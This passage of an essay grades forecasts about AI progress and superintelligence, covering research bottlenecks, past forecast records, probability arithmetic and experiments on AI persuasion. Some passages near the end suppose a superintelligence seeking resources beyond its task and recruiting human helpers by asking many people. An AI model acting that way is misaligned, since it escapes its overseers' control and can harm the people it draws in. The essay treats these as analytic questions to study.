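The bottleneck argument gives strong reason to doubt infinite growth but little reason to doubt a tenfold speed-up, which its own example allows. Ord notes that AI research moving ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress every year, with many of the same dangers, even if the progress curve kept its shape. *Rebooting the singularity* similarly distinguishes a strong hypothesis from a weak one, which is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying.

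The argument from linear gains depends on the scale used to measure them. Thorstad measures progress in chess and Go in Elo, but the same programs' odds of winning improved exponentially. His opponents could cite those odds when he invites them to name a measure that shows exponential progress. They would still have to explain why odds at chess, or anything like them, should track the ability to design better AI, and nobody has done that convincingly.

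Thorstad's most persuasive point is that a short record can prove little. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that a small advantage in design ability leads to a large improvement in the resulting designs, citing the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that one episode from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, is no evidence of whether such returns would last through many rounds of improvement. The same reasoning limits what sceptics can conclude from today's diminishing returns.

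Both sides had also left out the limits on doing research in parallel. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that the usual models allow arbitrarily fast progress if enough researchers work at once. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try changes, see the results and try again. How many researchers can usefully work at the same time depends on tools for dividing and combining their work. The usual forecasts hold if these tools improve as fast as the AI workforce grows. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower, and below a certain rate growth is only exponential.

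Copies of one mind also share its mistakes, which makes them harder to use in large numbers. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. One *Rebooting the singularity* co-author answered a similar objection by imagining copies of Ava, a talented engineer, and arguing that each copy could retrain and have new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for weaker candidates. The critic who raised the objection accepted this for a few copies but not for a whole company of them.

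Trammell proposes an experiment that could narrow the disagreement. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much each group achieved in a fixed time. They could then see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

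## Grading a forecast and giving it a probability

Until someone runs an experiment like Trammell's, forecasters will keep disagreeing about how fast AI can improve and where that improvement will stop. They can still identify what kind of support each forecast has, check how well past forecasts with that kind of support have done, and work out a rough probability.

### A scale of support

Here are seven kinds of support, from strongest to weakest, with the usual way each one misleads people.

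1. A theorem, such as Turing's on the halting problem. People apply it to something it doesn't cover.
2. A well-tested physical law, such as the conservation of energy. People assume it limits a whole task when it limits only one method.
3. An analysed design, such as Tsiolkovsky's rocket. A vital part turns out to be missing or impossible to build.
4. A measured trend, such as the growth of computation in AI training. The trend stops, or the test runs out of hard questions.
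5. An argument from plausible premises, such as the one for instrumental convergence. One premise is false, or true only sometimes.
6. An analogy, such as Vinge's goldfish. The two cases differ in the respect that matters.
7. A bare conjecture, which has only somebody's confidence behind it.

An existing example, such as the human brain, supports a forecast at least as well as an analysed design does, but only for claims about very similar things. The order has other exceptions. Genewein and colleagues note that computation per dollar has grown steadily for six decades, and a trend that long is better support than a design that contains black boxes.

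A forecast that needs several steps is only as well supported as its weakest step. Suppose someone predicts that a superintelligence will cover the Sahara with solar panels to run its computers. The physics of solar panels is well established, but the claim that a superintelligence would want to build them depends on a weaker argument about what agents want, so the whole forecast gets the same grade as that argument.

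A forecast's grade measures how well it is supported, while its probability also depends on how much it rules out. No law or trend shows that the first superintelligence won't come from Liechtenstein, but that forecast is almost certainly right because it rules out only one small country. A forecast that it will come from a laboratory in Texas in March 2031 could have far better support and would still probably be wrong, because it rules out every other place and month.

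### Two other ways to sort predictions

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying they think it is fairly easy to see that physics permits something and to predict that somebody will eventually do it, but much harder to predict when. On the book's website, *But won’t we run out of data* applies this reasoning to the worry that AI will run short of data or electricity. A person runs on about 100 watts and learns from much less data than a language model, so a mind can do both. The answer predicts that researchers will probably get round any shortage, though it allows that present techniques might still stall.

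Separating the outcome from the date is useful, but the easy call in this example combines two claims that rest on different evidence. We know a mind can run on 100 watts because one already does. The prediction that researchers will build such a mind depends largely on an analogy with earlier problems that people solved once they knew a solution existed. That prediction also has no deadline, so its defenders can always ask for more time.

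Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, use "prediction" for anything that changes what we should expect, including a claim that something is impossible. They sort predictions into four types: dates and outcomes, scenarios ("if this happens, that will follow"), plans ("if someone tries this, it will work") and general statements about the field. They also list six methods of making predictions, which correspond roughly to places on the scale.

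| Method | What the forecaster relies on | Usual place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Known causes and effects | Physical law or analysed design |
| Non-causal model | A pattern whose causes are unclear | Measured trend |
| Outside view | What happened in similar cases | Trend if there are many cases, otherwise analogy |
| Philosophical argument | Premises and logic | Argument from plausible premises |
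| Expert authority | An expert's judgement | Bare conjecture, unless the expert has a good record |
| Non-expert authority | Anyone else's judgement | Bare conjecture |

Armstrong and Sotala recommend reducing each prediction to something that an observation could refute. Doing so helps to clarify, for example, why superintelligence could still be possible even though Bruce Edmonds showed that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible circumstance. A machine could still outdo every human in every situation that humans ever meet, and those are the only situations in which people could observe it.

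They also suggest imagining that history had gone a little differently and asking whether the model would still have worked. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, seems to depend only on a market economy and the absence of a great catastrophe. Hanson's model, which used the dates of past economic revolutions to predict another, does worse on this test because it implies that the industrial revolution had to come roughly when it did.

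### What happened to earlier forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 forecasts, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. Whatever year they were writing in, forecasters most often predicted AI in about twenty years, and 34 of the 95 forecasts fell between 16 and 25 years ahead. The 15 forecasts that had already failed followed the same pattern. The forecasts didn't support the popular joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 that could test it, only 12 came within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

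Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts', was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column. The column recorded how people had reached their forecasts, not whether they were experts, so five people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. In Armstrong's recount, 54% of forecasts by researchers working on artificial general intelligence gave dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% by other AI researchers, 47% by futurists and 13% by everyone else. The groups do differ, but the count doesn't show which is right. People who work on human-level AI may know more about it, or they may have chosen the field because they were already optimistic.

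Forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, can be checked against a clear result. In November 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more, according to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). The next year, superforecasters in a tournament put it at 2.3%, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reports that an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 under the contestants' rules, with no tools or internet access.

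Christiano proposed scoring the bet in bits. A forecaster gains one bit on a rival by giving the actual outcome twice the probability the rival did. Yudkowsky therefore gained one bit on Christiano and 2.8 on the superforecasters. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only an eighth of a bit on Yudkowsky, because his 92% for that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

All of these forecasters thought gold unlikely. A prediction market that a reader opened under Christiano's post did better. It stood at 58% until another reader bet it down to 40%. One commenter chose 30% and, when asked why, offered only an intuition that gold would be easier than most people thought. That guess beat Yudkowsky's, which shows how little we can learn about anyone's method from one result. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion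 Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's questions, on which superforecasters and subject experts did equally well overall.

Experts have also been wrong, so far, about what kind of thing advanced AI would be. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked 170 people in 2012 and 2013 which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs, and let them choose several. Cognitive science came first, with 47.9%. Only 39.6% chose neural networks and 35.5% chose large datasets, but the leading systems of 2026 are neural networks trained on enormous datasets. A machine that does most jobs may still need more from cognitive science, so the forecast could still prove right. The most-cited AI researchers did well on brain emulation. None of those who replied chose it, while 46% of people from conferences on artificial general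 intelligence did.

Physical laws have the best record of these methods. The French Academy refused in 1775 to examine any more perpetual-motion machines, and it has never missed a discovery as a result. Analysed designs seem to have a good record too, but people remember the usual examples because they worked. Trends such as Moore's law have often held for decades, though the famous curve for world population failed. Philosophical arguments about AI have hardly any record, because few of them predict anything that could be checked by a given date.

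Unaided judgement does badly. Armstrong reports in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that, in a set of case studies, experts were generally overconfident and models did better than their judgement. Surveys also give unstable answers. Sarma and colleagues describe one in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, although the two questions sound almost the same.

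None of these results concerns a mind beyond the human range. People already competed in the olympiad and could mark the answers. Experts need quick feedback, and nobody has had any about superintelligences. Christiano and Yudkowsky have disagreed for years about how advanced AI will develop, but they looked for other clean disagreements that events would settle in time and found none. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says that questions due by 2030 should help show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risks. Nobody yet knows whether those people also forecast well over longer periods.

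### Multiplying the steps

Suppose somebody forecasts that a superintelligence will end human ageing within twenty years of its arrival. At least six things have to be true:

1. The superintelligence, or whoever controls it, wants to end ageing.
2. It has laboratories and enough money.
3. Ageing has few enough causes for medicine to treat them all.
4. It finds treatments that work in living people.
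5. The trials finish in time.
6. Most people can get the treatments and agree to take them.

Each step might seem quite likely. If each has an 80% chance, given that the ones before it are true, the chance of all six is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 26%

So a story can be plausible at every step and still probably be false.

Each step's probability should assume that the steps before it are true, which can greatly change the total. If a superintelligence that wanted to end ageing would have a 95% chance at each of the other steps, the total would be 62%. A critic can also make any forecast look very unlikely by splitting its steps without raising the probability of each part. If a step with an 80% chance is split into two equally likely parts, each part must have a chance of about 89% for the combined chance to stay at 80%.

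Several routes may also lead to the same result. Yudkowsky, in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, recommends picturing more than one way the future could go, and asking whether a possibility is allowed or prohibited before asking whether it will happen. If three independent routes each have a 26% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60%.

### Correcting for a flawed argument

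Another calculation applies to claims of extreme confidence. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is right only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and the event is 1% likely if it is. Then

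P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

which is one in 100,000, or ten thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues used 0.1% for both numbers and got just over one in a million. Nearly all of the answer comes from the chance of a mistake, so improving the original calculation to one in a trillion would make almost no difference.

If anything, 0.1% underestimates the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospitals get 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill someone.

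They also suggest checking an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. Bickerton's mistake about rockets was in his model, and Armstrong and Sotala's was in how they handled their data.

The correction barely affects moderate probabilities and might turn 10% into 10.001%. It matters more for claims that something is impossible, whose probability it raises, and claims that something is certain, whose probability it lowers. A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million.

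### Six claims about a superintelligence

The table grades six claims, assuming that somebody has already built a digital superintelligence. The probabilities are judgements, and a reasonable person could defend different ones.

| Claim | Support | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot decide every halting question | Theorem | Above 99.9% |
| It would travel faster than light | Bare conjecture, against a well-tested law | 0.01% |
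| It could think a thousand times faster than a human | Analysed design, with one uncertain part | 90% |
| It would seek resources | Argument from plausible premises | 70% |
| It would end ageing within twenty years | Bare conjecture at several steps | 25% |
| It could persuade anyone of anything | Bare conjecture, against experiments | Below 1% |

The weakest step in the claim about halting is the assumption that no physical process can compute what a program can't, because Turing's theorem covers only programs. An experiment that found a process that could would change the grade, but less than one might expect. A machine using that process might settle every halting question about ordinary programs, but Turing's argument would then apply to machines of this new kind, and none of them could settle every halting question about machines of the same kind.

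Faster-than-light travel requires relativity to fail in some relevant way and a mind to be able to exploit the failure. If each chance is 1%, which is probably generous, the chance of both is one in 10,000. The second step is the weaker one, because a small error in relativity need not allow anybody to build a ship. Repeated faster-than-light signals between independent laboratories would raise the grade, but one striking measurement would not be enough. In 2011 physicists reported neutrinos that seemed to beat light by about 60 billionths of a second over 730 kilometres, and the main cause was a badly connected cable.

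The claim that a mind could think a thousand times faster than a human rests mostly on known hardware. A mind that fast could span about 30 kilometres before signal delays became a problem, so even a large data centre is small enough to house it. The weakest step is the assumption that faster chips would speed up one mind, when they might only allow more copies of it. If good thinking needs a long chain of steps that must be done in order, a thousand times more hardware might not make one mind any faster. The claim would become nearly certain if an AI did an expert's reasoning at a hundred times human speed.

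The grade for seeking resources depends on what "seek" means. The 70% is the probability that a superintelligence with a long project to finish, and no instruction against acquiring resources, would try to get more computers or money than it started with. The weakest step in the argument is the one Gallow attacked, from "resources would be useful" to "it would pursue them". Taking resources that people need deserves a much lower probability, because the superintelligence's goal would also have to outweigh anything its training had taught it about people. Researchers could improve both estimates by giving AI agents months-long projects and easy chances to take more than the work requires, then counting how often they do.

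No known law makes ageing inevitable, because a living body takes in energy and can use it for repairs. The 25% comes from the six steps above. The weakest steps are those about the number of causes and how long trials take. Without the twenty-year deadline, the probability would be much higher. A treatment that let mice live several times their normal lifespan would raise the grade considerably, and so would a reliable early test of whether a treatment was slowing ageing in people. Evidence that nobody could repair some of the brain's damage without destroying memories would lower it.

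### Persuading anyone of anything

The claim about persuasion covers every person and every belief, so a single listener who stays unpersuaded would refute it. Experiments in 2026 found that AI is already better than people at changing minds, but its effect is limited.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and four of them were world champions. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by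 21.

The advantage seems to come mainly from how much the AI says. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. The total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims, and participants were poor at telling which claims were false.

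A superintelligence could write far more than the unrestricted AI did, but people wouldn't have time to read it all during the conversation. The AI's messages averaged 294 words, and a conversation had six or seven of them, or about 1,900 words in total. Reading that many words at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute takes eight minutes of a 14-minute conversation. People would therefore have time to read less than twice as much, so most further improvement would have to come from better word choice or from longer and more frequent conversations. The experiment doesn't show how much the word choice could improve.

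The AI failed to win over more than half of the participants who had opposed the policy. After talking to it, 48% of them supported the policy, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

People in these conversations had agreed to take part and could see that somebody was arguing with them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The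 paper points out that a chatbot can't force anyone to have such a conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) also found no evidence that AI's success in studies had carried over outside them.

A superintelligence might be much more persuasive than these systems. But the weakest step in the claim is from shifting average opinion to persuading every individual, and none of the experiments comes close to showing that. They also tested ordinary policy questions, which are a small part of "anything". The grade would rise if an AI got nearly everyone in a group to act against a strong conviction and the change lasted for months, or if psychologists discovered a weakness that all people share and that words alone can exploit.

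A much weaker claim would be enough for most of the dangers people have in mind. A superintelligence that wanted help wouldn't need to persuade any particular person. If it could ask a million people and one in a thousand agreed, it would have a thousand helpers.
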